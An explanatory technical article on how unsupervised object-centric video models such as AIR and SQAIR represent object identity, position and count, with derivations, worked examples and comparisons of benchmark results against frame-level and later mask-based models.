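# Interpretability of unsupervised object-centric video models: object identity, position and counting

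## What are object-centric video models, and what would make one interpretable?

An object-centric video model is a neural network that represents a scene as a set of separate objects, with some of its internal variables reserved for each one. Most of these models learn from raw videos, without labels for where the objects are or which object in one frame is the same as which in the next. The common alternative is a frame-level model, which encodes each frame as a single code with no part reserved for any object.

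In a short example video, a red ball rolls to the right and a blue ball rolls to the left. They cross in the middle, where the red ball hides the blue one for a few frames, and then move apart. Someone looking at a trained model's internal variables would want to know which ball is which before and after the crossing, where each ball is, and how many there are, including in the frames where only one is visible.

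In *Sequential Attend, Infer, Repeat*, Kosiorek, Kim and colleagues (2018) presented their model SQAIR as "an interpretable deep generative model for videos of moving objects". SQAIR has separate variables for what each object looks like, where it is and whether it is there, so there is an obvious place to look for identity, position and count. They described the latent variables of a frame-level comparison model as "not structured, nor easily interpretable". Both judgments are about architecture, and experiments are needed to show whether each variable represents what it is named for after training.

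### Learning to describe a frame

The training signal comes from the video itself. An encoder network turns a frame into a shorter list of numbers, a decoder network turns the list back into an image, and a reconstruction loss measures how far that image is from the original. The numbers in the list are latent variables, which are quantities the model infers from the video and uses to reconstruct or predict it. A colour frame of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500 values, so an encoder limited to 20 numbers cannot copy the pixels and has to produce a more compact description. For the two balls, one such description is two positions, two colours, a shared radius and which ball is in front, twelve numbers in all. Researchers hope that compression will push the network towards descriptions like this one, but the loss does not guarantee it.

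Many video models build on the variational autoencoder (VAE), from Kingma and Welling's *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). Here the encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes, $q(z\mid x)$, usually a Gaussian with a mean and a variance for each latent variable. The decoder defines a distribution over images given a code, $p(x\mid z)$. A third distribution, the prior $p(z)$, describes what codes look like before anyone has seen a frame, and in the basic version it is a standard Gaussian. Training maximises

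$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\left[\log p(x\mid z)\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\right).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and with Gaussian pixel noise of fixed size it amounts to a squared-error penalty. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution for this frame departs from the prior. For a single latent variable with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ it equals $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\log\sigma^2)$. This is zero when $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$, and a variable with those values for every frame carries no information about the frame. Encoding information in a latent variable therefore increases the objective only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than the divergence it adds. The objective is a lower bound on $\log p(x)$, the log-probability the model assigns to the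 frame, so maximising it is a reasonable way to fit the data. After training, decoding a code drawn from the prior gives a sample, which is a new image rather than a reconstruction of an input frame.

### Predictors that average and predictors that sample

A video predictor takes the frames so far and outputs the next one, usually with a recurrent network that carries a summary of the past from step to step. In a deterministic predictor, the same past always yields the same next frame. This works while the balls roll in straight lines, but suppose the blue ball hits a bump and is equally likely to veer up or down. For a pixel that has value $v_1$ in one future and $v_2$ in the other, the expected squared error of a prediction $v$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(v-v_1)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}(v-v_2)^2$. The average, $(v_1+v_2)/2$, minimizes this error, so a network trained on squared error draws a faint ball in both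 places. Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015), in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*, pointed out that the average is the best choice even when it is a value that almost never occurs.

In the moving regions of 378 test clips of human actions, their network trained with a squared-error loss scored 27.6 decibels for the next frame on peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel accuracy on which higher is better. This was worse than repeating the last input frame, which scored 28.6. They reached 31.5 by adding a penalty on blurred edges and an adversarial loss, in which a second network learns to tell predicted frames from real ones, though this version also had extra training on larger patches. Its predictions are sharper, but it still produces only one future for each sequence of input frames.

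Stochastic predictors sample a future instead. The variational recurrent neural network (VRNN), from *A Recurrent Latent Variable Model for Sequential Data* (Chung, Kastner and colleagues, 2015), has a VAE at every time step. The recurrent network's state after step $t-1$ sets the mean and variance of the Gaussian prior at step $t$, which would be fixed in a standard VAE, so which codes are likely depends on what has happened so far. Chung and colleagues tested the VRNN on speech and handwriting, and on all four speech datasets it beat a variant whose prior did not depend on the past. For video, *Stochastic Variational Video Prediction* (Babaeizadeh, Finn and colleagues, 2017) introduced a model that predicts a different possible future for each sample of its latent variables.

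Denton and Fergus (2018), in *Stochastic Video Generation with a Learned Prior*, brought the past-dependent prior to video. They tested it on videos of handwritten digits that bounce off the walls of the frame at random angles and speeds. A deterministic network with the same encoder, decoder and recurrent part gave sharp predictions until a digit hit a wall, and then blurred. The stochastic version predicted a sharp digit moving off in a plausible direction that varied from sample to sample. Denton and Fergus interpret the learned prior as a predictive model of uncertainty, with low variance along most of a trajectory and high variance at the moment of contact. A person could inspect this variance in a frame-level model, but with two balls on the screen, they could tell from a jump in variance only that something unpredictable was about to happen, not which ball it would happen to.

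### Why a shared code has no address for a ball

Sampling removes the blur, but it does not give each ball a separate part of the representation. In Denton and Fergus's model for moving digits, the encoder turns the whole frame into 128 numbers. A recurrent network combines these with 10 sampled latent variables and passes the result to the decoder. Any of the 128 numbers may depend on every digit in the frame, and adding a digit does not add more numbers. The 10 sampled variables describe the scene even less, since they are meant to carry information that past frames do not determine. The decoder also has direct connections from the encoder's layers at the last real frame, so the static background can bypass the 128 numbers.

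Good reconstruction does not fix this. Let the balls' horizontal positions be $a$ and $b$, and suppose a model has two latent variables for them. It could store $a$ in one and $b$ in the other, or it could store $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$. A decoder can undo the mixing and redraw the frame perfectly. If $a$ and $b$ are independent standard Gaussians, then so are the two mixtures, and the prior fits them just as well. But neither mixture is the position of a ball, and raising the first one moves both balls to the right. A trained network can mix many more numbers in far more complicated ways.

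This is also why the VRNN, the frame-level model, has no entry for counting in Kosiorek and colleagues' results. They scored SQAIR by adding up its presence variables and comparing the sum with the true number of objects. The VRNN has no presence variables, so it could not be scored this way. The count may still be decodable from the VRNN's code, meaning that a readout trained with labels could recover it.

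Frame-level codes are still the norm. According to *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), most video world models predict in the latent space of an autoencoder trained by reconstruction. (A world model is a network that predicts how an environment changes, often in response to an agent's actions.) In *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026) describe most world models as learning representations of the environment as a whole. Their model instead splits the code into slots, each meant for one object.

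The observer of the two balls can learn only part of what they wanted to know from a slot. In Nishimoto and Matsubara's model, each slot's latent state consists of 16 variables with 8 possible values each, and none is designated as horizontal position. The encoder also outputs the slots in random order, so the training procedure matches them with the predicted slots before comparing the two. "Object-centric" means only that each object has its own part of the representation. Including variables with names like "position" is a further design choice, which SQAIR makes but many later models do not.

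### Why anyone wants to look inside

Much of the interest comes from people who want machines to act on a model's predictions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes proving that an AI system meets a safety specification relative to a world model. Such a proof is only as reliable as the world model, so the paper argues that the model "ideally should be interpretable and understandable", and that people should be able to audit or monitor its relevant parts at run time. It rates world-modelling approaches from 0 to 5 by how much safety they could provide, with a trained black-box simulator at level 1 and causal models that human experts have fully audited at level 3. Readable object positions would not by themselves move a neural network from level 1 to level 3, because the learned rules for how the objects move would still need auditing.

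Inspection can also reveal that a model's latent state is missing information. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) reports robot experiments on cooking-like tasks in which the latent state failed to capture safety-relevant quantities that are hard to see, such as temperature in ordinary camera images, and controllers that relied on that state failed to avoid danger. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that a compact latent state may compress hazard information or make it hard to audit. They regard object-based and spatial models as more explicit, but add that these may miss rare or hidden objects. Such omissions are much harder to find by checking a list of objects than errors in the entries are.

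The most concrete example is an agent trained to play Pong. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents that use a readable decision tree to choose moves from a list of objects, their properties and the relations between them. The tree showed that the Pong agent placed its paddle largely by the height of the opponent's paddle and mostly ignored the ball. This shortcut works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay, so their heights correlate at above 99%. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it playing, the agent fell to the level of random play. Conventional agents that worked from pixels did too, even though maps of which pixels mattered to them had highlighted the ball and both paddles. After the researchers removed the opponent from the object list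 and retrained the agent, it could play both versions.

That is good evidence that correct object-level variables are useful. It is weaker evidence about unsupervised discovery, because Delfosse and colleagues took their objects from a near-perfect extractor that reads the game's memory. In a separate test, they added 5% missed detections and a few pixels of position noise, and agents with neural networks in place of the trees still learned comparable policies on every game but one. But a model that finds objects by itself may make other kinds of errors, such as merging two balls or swapping them.

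### Three things "interpretable" can mean

Authors who call a video model interpretable may mean any of three properties, and a variable can have one without the others.

A quantity in a model may be readable, meaning that the architecture stores it in a fixed place and uses it in a fixed way, so a person can look it up without training anything else. Variables like this are called explicit. SQAIR's presence variables are an example, and their sum is the number of balls. Getting the same number from a frame-level code requires training a probe, a small classifier or regressor that learns from labelled examples to map the code to the property. Readability depends on the model's design and not on successful training, so even an untrained SQAIR has readable position variables, although they don't indicate where the balls are.

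A variable may track the property it is named after better on some data than on others. SQAIR's count matched the true number of objects in 99.7% of frames with moving digits, but in only 57% of frames in a set of pedestrian surveillance videos, even though the variable and the way of reading it were the same. Kosiorek and colleagues attributed the spurious and repeated pedestrian detections mostly to flaws in the earlier background-removal step, and they expected more data to help. Tracking can also fail over time. In *iSEE*, Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues (2026) explain how this happens in standard slot-based video models, which fully update every slot on every frame. While the red ball covers the blue one, the blue ball's slot takes in the red ball, because that is what is visible at that spot. We can still read the slot afterwards, but it may no longer represent the blue ball.

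An intervention can test whether the model uses a variable as its name suggests. Changing the blue ball's position variable and decoding should move the blue ball by the right amount and change nothing else. The mixed code $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ fails this test even though it helps to redraw every frame perfectly. The model may also not use a variable at all. Denton and Fergus caution that if training puts too much weight on the divergence term, the network may ignore its latent variables and become a deterministic predictor. Probes cannot show whether the model uses a variable, because they can recover information that does not affect the output. Earlier researchers had used linear probes to locate a frame-level video encoder's code for motion direction. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) goes further by altering the encoder's internal representations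 directly.

Whether a variable is used also depends on the part of the system. A decoder may draw the ball exactly where the position variable specifies, while a downstream planner or policy relies on something else. In the Pong agent, the ball's coordinates were readable and almost exactly right, but the agent's moves still depended on the opponent's paddle.

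## How does a model with separate appearance, position and presence variables work?

SQAIR extends AIR, a model from *Attend, Infer, Repeat* (Eslami, Heess and colleagues, 2016) that handles one image at a time. AIR gives each object in an image a "what" code for its appearance, a "where" vector for its position and size, and a "pres" variable that is 1 if the object is there and 0 if it is not. It learned to infer these variables from unlabelled images. SQAIR keeps the variables and adds a way to carry them from frame to frame.

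### How AIR draws an image

AIR is a variational autoencoder with an unusual decoder, which follows a fixed recipe. Only one step of the recipe is a learned network:

$$n\sim\mathrm{Geom}(\rho),\qquad z^{\text{what},i}\sim\mathcal N(0,I),\qquad z^{\text{where},i}\sim\mathcal N(0,\Sigma)\quad\text{for } i=1,\dots,n,$$

$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{ST}\!\left(f^{\text{dec}}(z^{\text{what},i}),\,z^{\text{where},i}\right),\qquad x\sim\mathcal N(y,\sigma_x^2 I).$$

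The number of objects, $n$, has a geometric prior, $p(n)=(1-\rho)\rho^n$. This is like flipping a biased coin repeatedly, where each flip either adds an object, with probability $\rho$, or ends the series. AIR stores $n$ as presence variables, $n$ ones followed by a zero, and their sum is the count. For example, an image with two digits has the presence variables 1, 1, 0. The prior sets no upper limit on $n$, but Eslami and colleagues limited it to three in their experiments with digits.

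Each object then gets an appearance code of 50 numbers and a position vector containing a scale, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. The glimpse decoder, $f^{\text{dec}}$, is the learned network that turns the appearance code into a small image patch called a glimpse. The spatial transformer, ST, resizes the glimpse and moves it into place, and AIR adds the placed glimpses to get $y$. The model treats the real image $x$ as $y$ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

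Even before training, this design limits what each variable can do. The glimpse decoder never receives the position vector, which can only scale and shift the decoder's output. An object whose presence variable is 0 adds nothing to the image.

Adding the glimpses together also means that the model can't show one object in front of another. Where the red ball covers the blue ball, the sum is magenta instead of red. SQAIR also adds its glimpses, and Kosiorek and colleagues list this as something to improve, partly because a better rule could help with hidden objects. The problem is less serious for white digits on a black background, which both papers mostly used.

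### One coordinate through the spatial transformer

*Spatial Transformer Networks* (Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues, 2015) introduced the spatial transformer, which lets a network crop, shift and resize an image and still learn by gradient descent. AIR uses it to crop a glimpse out of the frame during inference and to paste a glimpse back in during drawing.

Coordinates run from −1 at the left edge of an image to 1 at the right edge. With scale $s$ and shift $t$, a point at $u$ in the glimpse corresponds to $v=su+t$ in the frame. Suppose the frame is 50 pixels wide, $s=0.4$ and $t=0.3$. The glimpse's left edge, $u=-1$, corresponds to $v=-0.1$, and its right edge, $u=1$, to $v=0.7$. One unit is 25 pixels, so the glimpse covers the frame from pixel 22.5 to pixel 42.5, a window 20 pixels wide.

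To paste the glimpse, the transformer finds the matching glimpse point for each frame pixel, $u=(v-t)/s=2.5v-0.75$. The frame point $v=0.5$ takes its brightness from $u=0.5$, three quarters of the way across the glimpse. The frame point $v=0.9$ maps to $u=1.5$, outside the glimpse, so it stays black. If $t$ rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the same digit appears 5 pixels further right. The vertical coordinate works the same way, with its own shift and the same scale.

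Most of these points fall between pixels, so the transformer interpolates. Halfway between a pixel of brightness 0.2 and one of brightness 0.8 to its right, it returns 0.5, and this value rises by 0.6 per pixel as the point moves right. Gradient descent can use this slope to shift a glimpse in the direction that improves the reconstruction, without being given the digit's true position.

The raw value of the position variable may need to be converted into a location. The model in Pyro's *Attend Infer Repeat*, a tutorial for the Pyro programming library, stores the numbers used for pasting instead of those used for cropping. In the example these are a scale of 2.5 and a shift of −0.75, and the digit's centre is minus the shift divided by the scale, or 0.3. Reading −0.75 as the position would place the digit on the wrong side of the frame. A large scale here also means a small object. The variable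 is still explicit, because a person can convert it without training anything.

### How AIR finds the objects

Inference runs the recipe backwards, from an image to a list of objects. AIR uses a recurrent network that describes one object per step. At each step the network takes the image, together with a memory of the objects it has already described, and outputs a probability that there is another one. If the sampled presence variable is 0, inference stops. If it is 1, the network outputs a position, the spatial transformer crops the image there, and an encoder turns the crop into an appearance code. The full distribution over descriptions is

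$$q(z\mid x)=q(z^{\text{pres},n+1}=0\mid z^{1:n},x)\prod_{i=1}^{n}q(z^{i},z^{\text{pres},i}=1\mid z^{1:i-1},x).$$

Each object's variables depend on those of the earlier objects, $z^{1:i-1}$. Without that dependence, two steps could describe the same digit.

The objective penalizes unexplained bright pixels and added objects, but nothing in this procedure defines a digit. With noise of 0.3, omitting a digit made of 100 fully bright pixels lowers the log-probability of the image by $100/(2\times0.3^2)$, or about 556. Adding the digit incurs one penalty from the geometric prior, whose setting affects the count, and another from the divergence of the digit's appearance and position variables.

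Kosiorek's blog post *Implementing Attend, Infer, Repeat* explains why this trade-off tends to pick out objects. Pixels vary together within an object but not between separate objects, so a single code needs less information to describe one whole object than to describe parts of two. "Object" here means whatever takes little information to describe separately. When Eslami and colleagues trained AIR on handwritten characters from 50 alphabets and allowed it four steps, it split the characters into pieces resembling pen strokes, so the sum of the presence variables on those images would count pieces rather than characters.

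Eslami and colleagues trained AIR on 60,000 images of 50 by 50 pixels, each with zero, one or two non-overlapping digits. The model treated each digit as a separate piece, located it and used one step for it. It never used the third step. But it had not learned a general procedure for counting. When they showed it three digits, it almost always gave the wrong count, which they attributed to the recurrent network having learned that images never contain more than two. A variant that receives the difference between the image and the drawing so far, instead of the image, generalised well to three digits.

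### From images to video

Running AIR separately on each frame would find the two balls but not keep track of which is which. In Eslami and colleagues' experiments, AIR processed the digits in an order that depended on their positions, and this order varied between training runs. If the order were left to right, slot 1 would hold the red ball before the balls cross and the blue ball afterwards.

SQAIR processes each frame in two phases instead. Propagation goes through the objects from the previous frame and either updates or drops each one. Discovery then adds objects that are new. With $\mathcal P_t$ for the propagated objects, $\mathcal D_t$ for the discovered ones and $D_t$ for the number discovered, the generative model is

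$$p(x_{1:T},z_{1:T},D_{1:T})=p^D(D_1,z_1^{\mathcal D_1})\prod_{t=2}^{T}p^P(z_t^{\mathcal P_t}\mid z_{t-1})\,p^D(D_t,z_t^{\mathcal D_t}\mid z_t^{\mathcal P_t})\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid z_t).$$

The last factor applies AIR's drawing procedure to every frame. The propagation prior, $p^P$, predicts each object's new appearance, position and presence from its history. It multiplies the probability of presence by the object's previous presence variable, so an object absent in one frame cannot be propagated to the next. The discovery prior, $p^D$, gives the probability of each possible number of new objects, given how many objects propagation has kept. New objects take their appearance and position from fixed Gaussians, as in AIR.

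During inference, propagation treats each existing object in the same sequence of steps:

1. SQAIR predicts where the object should be from its last position and its history, and crops a glimpse of the new frame at that spot.
2. A relation network combines this glimpse with the object's previous variables and with the new variables of the object updated just before it. Its output sets the distribution of the new position.
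3. SQAIR crops a second glimpse at the new position and uses it to update a temporal network, which holds the object's history.
4. It samples the new appearance code, and then the presence variable, which determines whether the object stays.

The temporal network runs forward through the video with a separate state for each object, so it can carry information such as a ball's direction of travel. The relation network runs across the objects within one frame, so that each update depends on the updates before it. Kosiorek and colleagues consider the relation network essential for handling interactions and overlaps. Both networks have access to the frame only through glimpses, a restriction that Kosiorek and colleagues introduced after versions with wider access swapped digits between slots.

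Discovery combines an encoding of the whole frame with a summary of all the objects that propagation has kept. It then adds one object per step, as AIR does, until a presence variable is 0. The summary is meant to stop discovery from adding a ball that already has a slot.

It is uncertain how much each part of SQAIR contributes. A reviewer of the SQAIR paper noted that no experiment tested the model without its relation network (NeurIPS, 2018). Kosiorek and colleagues also call the model very complex and say that such tests would be useful. Stanić and Schmidhuber (2019) came closest to running one in *R-SQAIR*, which adds networks that compute the interactions between all pairs of objects in parallel. On videos of four bouncing balls, this raised the average log-likelihood from 399.5 to 429.2 with one design and to 457.3 with another. This suggests that SQAIR's own handling of collisions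 could be improved, but it does not show how SQAIR would behave without a relation network.

### Reading the variables: an illustrative example

Suppose a video has three frames and two digits, a 3 that drifts slowly to the right and a 7 that leaves through the right edge. The following values are invented to show how a person would read the model's variables. Positions are the centres of the digits, converted to frame coordinates, with the horizontal coordinate first.

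| Frame | Slot 1 presence | Slot 1 position | Slot 2 presence | Slot 2 position | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (−0.5, 0.0) | 1 | (0.4, 0.2) | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | (−0.3, 0.0) | 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | (−0.1, 0.0) | 0 | none | 1 |

Discovery fills both slots in frame 1. In frame 2, propagation moves both digits and discovery adds nothing. In frame 3, propagation updates slot 1 and sets the presence variable of slot 2 to 0.

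The slot index identifies each digit over time. The digit at −0.1 in frame 3 is the one that started at −0.5, because both entries are in slot 1. The position columns show where each digit is, and adding up the presence variables gives the counts 2, 2 and 1. No column labels the digit in slot 1 as a 3. That information is somewhere in the 50 numbers of the appearance code, and to get it a person would have to decode the glimpse and look at it, or train a classifier.

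The model could also describe the same pixels differently, with slot 2 keeping presence 1 and position 1.5. If the 7 is 20 pixels wide, its half-width is 0.4, so a 7 centred at 1.5 lies entirely outside the frame. Frame 3 would look exactly the same, but the count would be 2. "Present" would then mean that the model is still tracking the digit, whether or not the digit is visible. If the model instead drops the 7 and the digit later returns, discovery has to introduce it as a new object, and the variables do not record that it is the same 7.

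### Training with a variable that is either 0 or 1

SQAIR's objective is a variation on the variational bound from the previous section. For each video, the inference network samples $K$ complete descriptions, and training maximises

$$\mathcal L_K=\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p(x_{1:T},z^{(k)}_{1:T})}{q(z^{(k)}_{1:T}\mid x_{1:T})}\right].$$

Each ratio is an importance weight, which is large when a description explains the video well and is plausible under the prior. With $K=1$ this is the ordinary bound. *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (2015), which introduced the objective, proves that adding samples never moves the bound further from the true log-probability. The average is inside the logarithm, so one good description can make up for several poor ones. Kosiorek and colleagues used $K=5$.

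Appearance and position are easy to train this way because they are continuous. The network can sample a position as $\mu+\sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise, so a small change in $\mu$ moves the sample and changes the drawing slightly. Presence has no such gradient because it is sampled as either 0 or 1. If the network raises the probability of an object from 0.50 to 0.51, a sampled 1 stays the same and so does the drawing.

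AIR gets around this with the identity

$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb E_{q}\left[\ell(z)\right]=\mathbb E_{q}\left[\ell(z)\,\nabla_\phi\log q(z)\right],$$

where $\ell$ is the score that a sampled description receives. The right-hand side requires only the score itself, not its derivative with respect to $z$. It is correct on average but very noisy. As an illustration, let the probability of presence be 0.5, and let the score be −100 with the object and −110 without it. The true gradient with respect to the probability is 10. A single sample gives −200 if the object is present and +220 if it is absent, so half of the updates point the wrong way. If we first subtract a baseline of −105 from the score, both samples give exactly 10.

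In practice, baselines are less exact, and Eslami and colleagues trained a separate network to predict them. In his implementation of AIR, Kosiorek measured a variance of about $10^{3}$ for the raw estimator, $10^{-1}$ with a learned baseline and $10^{-2}$ for ordinary backpropagation. Even with the baseline, about 80% of his training runs ended with the model using either no objects or the maximum number on every image, though he suspected that his code was partly the cause.

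SQAIR uses VIMCO, an estimator from *Variational Inference for Monte Carlo Objectives* (Mnih and Rezende, 2016) that needs no baseline network because the other samples for the same video provide the baseline. To score sample $j$, VIMCO takes the logarithm of the average importance weight and subtracts what that logarithm would have been if sample $j$'s weight were the geometric mean of the other weights. If the five weights are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, the sample with weight 6 gets a score of $\log 2-\log 1\approx0.69$, and each of the others gets about −0.05. Training therefore makes the presence values in the sample with weight 6 more likely and those in the other four slightly less likely. Kosiorek and colleagues also tried AIR's estimator on SQAIR and found it fragile, very sensitive to its settings and generally worse.

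### The moving-digit experiment

Kosiorek and colleagues trained SQAIR on 60,000 videos of moving handwritten digits and tested it on 10,000 others. Each video has ten frames of 50 by 50 pixels and contains zero, one or two digits with equal probability. The digits never overlap in the first frame but may later, and a digit that leaves the frame always comes back. The training sequences started at three frames and grew by one frame every 100,000 steps until they reached ten.

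The experiments compared two versions of SQAIR, one with fully connected layers (MLP) and one with convolutional layers (CONV), against two baselines, AIR and VRNN. AIR treated each frame as an unrelated image. VRNN, a frame-level model, had 165 latent variables per frame, the most that SQAIR or AIR could use. Most of the models had 2.1 to 2.9 million trainable parameters, while AIR had 1.7 million.

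| Model | Counting | Addition | Log-likelihood of video | Reconstruction | Divergence from prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONV-SQAIR | 0.9974 | 0.9990 | 6784.8 | 6923.8 | 134.6 |
| MLP-SQAIR | 0.9986 | 0.9998 | 6617.6 | 6786.5 | 164.5 |
| MLP-AIR | 0.9058 | 0.8644 | 6443.6 | 6830.6 | 352.6 |
| CONV-VRNN | not applicable | 0.8536 | 6561.9 | 6737.8 | 270.2 |
| MLP-VRNN | not applicable | 0.8059 | 5959.3 | 6108.7 | 218.3 |

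Counting is the fraction of frames in which the presence variables add up to the true number of digits. Addition is the accuracy of a separately trained classifier that predicts the sum of a frame's digits from its latent variables. The log-likelihood is an estimate from 1,000 samples, and reconstruction is the log-probability of the video given one sampled description. Higher is better for both. Divergence measures how much information the latent variables carry beyond what the prior predicts, so a lower value means a more compact description.

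Carrying objects forward between frames clearly helps. AIR has the largest divergence because it describes every digit from scratch in every frame, while SQAIR can predict most of a digit's variables from the previous frame. AIR also miscounts more than 9% of frames, against less than 0.3% for either version of SQAIR. AIR does better on still images without overlapping digits, where Pyro's version counted correctly about 98.7% of the time. Kosiorek and colleagues traced the errors on moving digits to overlaps, where AIR merges two digits into one object. SQAIR can keep both slots because the digits were usually apart in earlier frames.

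MLP-AIR reconstructs the videos better than MLP-SQAIR (6830.6 against 6786.5), but its counts are far worse. A model can reconstruct the pixels well with a single glimpse that contains two overlapping digits and still get the number of objects wrong.

The counting scores are direct evidence about the presence variables, because no one trained a readout to obtain them. Kosiorek and colleagues gave no such scores for position and identity. They showed both by drawing each slot's box over the frames in a fixed colour, but didn't measure the distance between boxes and digits or how often a digit changed slots. There was also little for discovery to detect after the first frame, because all the digits were part of the video from the start. On a harder version, where digits could appear or vanish at any time, they found that SQAIR easily detected new digits mid-sequence, but they supported this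 with an example and no accuracy figure.

### What the VRNN comparison can establish

The VRNN's counting entries are "not applicable" because it has no presence variables to add up, though its code may still contain the count. The NeurIPS reviewer objected that a classifier could learn to count from the VRNN's code, just as one had learned to add. Such a classifier's score would show whether the frame-level code contains the number of digits, but it would belong in a separate column from SQAIR's because it would measure decodability.

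The addition test is a fairer comparison in one respect, since every model gets a classifier of the same design, trained on labelled sums. It shows that the digits' values are easier to recover from SQAIR's appearance codes than from the VRNNs' codes. It cannot show that SQAIR's codes are readable, because a trained classifier interprets them. The convolutional VRNN also reached 85%, while always answering "zero" would be right about 37% of the time if an empty frame counts as a sum of zero, so its code contained much of the information about the digits.

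The VRNN may have held more information about the digits than its classifier received. The classifier for SQAIR received the appearance codes multiplied by the presence variables, which is everything SQAIR's decoder has for drawing the shapes of the digits. The classifier for the VRNN received only the 165 latent variables of the current frame. In Chung and colleagues' design, however, the decoder also receives the recurrent network's state, which summarises the earlier frames. A digit's shape can stay in that state without being repeated in each new set of latent variables, so a classifier given both the state and the latent variables might have scored higher. Kosiorek and colleagues attribute the VRNN's lower accuracy to its inability to separate overlapping digits and to codes that change too much from frame to frame, but this test cannot distinguish those explanations from the classifier's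 lack of access to the state.

Eslami and colleagues had earlier tested addition on still images with exactly two digits. Classifiers that used AIR's variables reached high accuracy with a fraction of the labels that a network working from raw pixels needed. They also did better than classifiers that used codes from a convolutional autoencoder, although the autoencoder reconstructed the images about as well as AIR did. Separate variables seem to reduce the number of labels needed to decode the digits, which is useful even when a trained readout is still necessary.

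The appearance variable is the least interpretable part of the design. A person can say what the horizontal shift does, but not what the seventeenth appearance number does. Kosiorek and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest training objectives that would encourage the model to represent separate properties of an object, such as slant or thickness, with separate numbers. Appearance can be made as readable as presence. In a three-dimensional version of AIR, Eslami and colleagues replaced the learned decoder with a graphics program that could draw a cube, a sphere or a cylinder. The "what" variable became a choice among these three shapes, which a person could read directly, but only because people had specified the possible objects in advance.

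### Pedestrians

The second test used recordings from five static surveillance cameras. Kosiorek and colleagues removed the background with standard software, converted the video to greyscale and cut out random squares of 64 by 64 pixels. This gave 3,150 training and 350 validation sequences, each five frames long with at most three people in a frame. They also changed the glimpse from a square to a 28 by 12 pixel rectangle to suit a standing person. The model still learned without labels, but these choices built in information about where the background was and the rough shape of a person.

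SQAIR's boxes often followed individual walkers, even when they were close together, but its count was correct in 57.12% of validation frames. That figure is hard to judge because there is no baseline score for this footage and no breakdown of how many frames contain zero, one, two or three people. A model that always gave the most common count might do nearly as well or much worse. Kosiorek and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the size of the training set. They had to stop training after 315,000 steps to prevent overfitting, compared with more than a million for the digits.

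The digit result is sensitive to the data. In the notes that accompany their code, Kosiorek and colleagues report that the settings they chose for digits also worked well for the pedestrians. They also report that the trained digit model can run on sequences of 100 frames, ten times as long as those it learned from, although the motion becomes much noisier. But other datasets needed new settings, especially for the pixel noise and for how readily the model adds and keeps objects. With the published settings, SQAIR breaks on moving digits that are 30% smaller.

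## What do later designs store about each object?

SQAIR finds new objects one at a time, adds their glimpses together so no object can hide another, and has no variable for the background. Later models removed these limits, and most also changed what they store about each object. Some kept named variables such as "position" and "depth". Others gave each object a vector of numbers with no assigned meanings and used masks to show which pixels belong to it.

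### Boxes with a depth: SCALOR and Tracking-by-Animation

SCALOR and Tracking-by-Animation are the closest to SQAIR. Both store variables for each object's position, depth and presence, and redraw the object by pasting a patch into the frame with a spatial transformer. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Object Representations for Video Sequences* (Weis, Chitta and colleagues, 2020) compared them with two mask-based models on the same synthetic videos.

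SCALOR divides the whole frame into a grid. Each grid cell proposes one object, with variables for whether it exists, where it is, its depth in the scene and what it looks like. All cells do this in parallel, so SCALOR can handle many more objects than a model that searches for them one at a time. SCALOR rejects proposals that overlap heavily with an object it is already tracking, and a recurrent network updates each tracked object's variables from frame to frame. SCALOR redraws the frame by pasting a decoded patch and mask for each object over a separately decoded background.

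With only one proposal per cell, two overlapping objects can end up in one box. Weis and colleagues found that SCALOR often merged objects that overlapped as they entered the scene. Adding proposals did not easily fix this, because the model was sensitive to their number. When two objects are merged, their existence variables add up to one instead of two, the same error AIR made with overlapping digits.

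Tracking-by-Animation compares the features of each new frame with the slots from the previous one and updates all slots in parallel. From each slot it produces a position, size, depth, shape and appearance, and it uses the depths to work out which object covers which. Training penalizes large boxes, which works when objects are all about the same size, but on videos with more varied shapes and sizes the model tended to assemble a large object from several small pieces. The method also needs standard software to remove the background beforehand, so it cannot handle a moving camera.

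In Weis and colleagues' tests, neither model did better than ViMON, which has no depth variable, when one object passed behind another, although one would expect a depth variable to help there. A person could read the depths, but there was no sign that they improved tracking.

### Masks and unnamed vectors: ViMON and OP3

Weis and colleagues built ViMON by extending MONet, a model for still images. For each frame, an attention network outputs one mask per slot, which gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1. A variational autoencoder then encodes the masked region as a vector. ViMON adds two connections through time. The attention network receives the mask that the model predicted for each slot from the previous frame, and a recurrent unit accumulates information about each slot's object. MONet alone found objects in individual frames but did not keep them in the same slots from frame to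 frame.

OP3 first divides the whole frame roughly into slots, then refines that division over several steps. A dynamics network then predicts each slot's next state from its current state and its interactions with every other slot. Both models redraw the frame by combining full-size images from all the slots, weighted by their masks.

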